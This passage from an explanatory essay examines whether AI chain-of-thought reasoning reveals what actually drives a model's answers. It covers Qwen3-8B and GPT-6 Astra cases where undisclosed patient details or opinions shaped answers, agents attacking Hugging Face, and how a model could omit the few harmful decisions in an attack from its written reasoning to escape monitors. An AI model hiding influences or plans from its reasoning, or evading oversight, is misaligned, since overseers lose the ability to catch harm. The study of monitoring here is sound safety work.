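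To measure influence, the researchers removed one piece of information about the patient and checked how much less often the model was right. If the model is right with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> when it has the information and *p*<sub>0</sub> when it doesn't, the information must have influenced at least this share of its correct answers:

(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / *p*<sub>1</sub>

For example, if accuracy fell from 50% to 40%, the share would be at least 20%. It could be higher, because the model may also have used the information in cases it would have got right anyway.

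The clearest failures came from Qwen3-8B when it had to choose among ten conditions for patients in a thyroid dataset. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers that needed a chain of thought, and a clinical field called "query on thyroxine" (thyroxine is a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. Yet the model almost never gave either as a reason. It often repeated all the patient's details at the start, but the researchers counted a detail as a reason only if the model later used it in its reasoning.

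The researchers averaged the percentages only over cases in which removing the information lowered the model's accuracy by more than eight percentage points. The percentages therefore apply to cases where the information had a sizeable influence, not to thyroid patients in general.

Bürger and colleagues then checked whether the model could have considered the patient's sex only after finishing its written reasoning, which would make this a Level 1 failure. They took chains of thought written without knowledge of the patient's sex and cut each one off where the model had settled on an answer. They then supplied the patient's sex, kept the earlier reasoning fixed and had the model answer. Supplying the patient's sex this late had only about 7% of the effect of supplying it from the start, and about 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence must therefore have passed through the written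 reasoning, even though a reader couldn't see it there, which puts these failures at Level 2 or above.

The researchers don't know why. The patient's sex may have nudged the reasoning towards one diagnosis, or the model may have reasoned about it internally. It may also have applied different normal ranges to men's and women's blood tests without saying so, as a doctor might, and that omission would hardly amount to a hidden plan.

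The tasks were harmless, and the largest model had 31 billion parameters. The results refute the general rule that necessary reasoning is readable, but they provide little evidence of how often an overseer would miss a plan to cause harm.

Similar omissions occur in much stronger models. In one of OpenAI's tests, a patient's opinion shifted GPT-6 Astra's answers to health questions, but the chain of thought contained what looked like an independent rationale. OpenAI had not asked the model to hide anything. Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so reading only the answers could sometimes reveal more about this influence than reading only the reasoning.

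OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that models tended to be easier to monitor when they thought for longer, although scores were very low on one test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Longer chains of thought closed most of the gap between Astra and Sol, but not on the questions involving a patient's opinion.

Bürger and colleagues hypothesize that a chain of thought becomes readable at Level 3.*m* once *m* is large enough, meaning that the harmful part itself needs many consecutive steps. They think the complex hints in the July 2025 experiment were very likely at this level, because the model had to work out the hint itself. This would explain why the July experiment found almost no hidden reasoning while theirs found a lot.

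They did not test the hypothesis or give a figure for *m*. They also make exceptions for models whose training directly shaped the chain of thought, models with strong control over what they write there, and models whose reasoning is illegible. The exception for control matters for Astra, which has much more control over its chain of thought than earlier OpenAI models.

### The levels of a cyberattack

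One of the paper's hypothetical examples is a model that needs a long chain of thought to understand a programming task and realise it can't solve it, but then cheats in a way that takes no planning. A model might likewise need written reasoning throughout a cyberattack but almost none to decide to attack. One of the agents that broke into Hugging Face used eight words to explain its decision to continue, and it could probably have continued without writing them.

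Whether the chain of thought reveals the attack depends partly on what the overseer needs to find out. Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy a spreadsheet, and the agent starts working out how to take control of another company's servers. The overseer doesn't need to know why the agent is doing this, because the hard reasoning is about the harmful act itself. This is therefore probably Level 3.*m*, and the argument from necessity works well.

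An agent's reasoning reveals less about its plan when the same reasoning could belong to legitimate work, as it could in much of the 2025 espionage campaign. Someone hired to test a network's security also has to work out how to take control of it, so the technical reasoning alone doesn't show whether the agent is attacking or testing. The difference is whether the agent has permission, which it may consider in a single step or not at all.

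To allow for this, the forty-decision example needs another number, *H*, the longest run of decisions that a reader would recognise as harmful. An overseer can rely on seeing part of the plan only if *S*, the number of decisions the model can make without writing, is smaller than *H*, and not just smaller than *D*, the number of decisions in the whole attack. Suppose that 37 of the forty decisions are ones a network administrator might also make, and the other three are about choosing a victim and going ahead. Model B, which can make ten decisions without writing, would still have to write during the attack, but it could leave out those three.

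*H* can never be larger than *D*. So a test in which a model fails at an attack without its chain of thought would show that the model has to write something, but that may be much less than an overseer needs.

Broad access probably makes *H* smaller, but stealth probably makes it larger, because an honest agent seldom has a reason to think at length about how to avoid being noticed. This supports Korbak and colleagues' view that monitoring is most promising against harms such as self-exfiltration. It also supports Anthropic's judgement that Mythos Preview probably couldn't leak its weights undetected without revealing its intention.

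Bürger and colleagues leave it to future work to measure which level dangerous behaviour reaches. The closest evidence for a frontier model comes from OpenAI, which found that GPT-6 Astra did not seem able to hide its reasoning on tasks that required reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade oversight, so they may not predict what a model with its own reasons would do. The findings also do not show how much of the reasoning in a real attack would have to be about the harm. By most estimates, Astra can do at least several minutes' worth of human thinking without writing anything down, which is more than enough to decide to attack.
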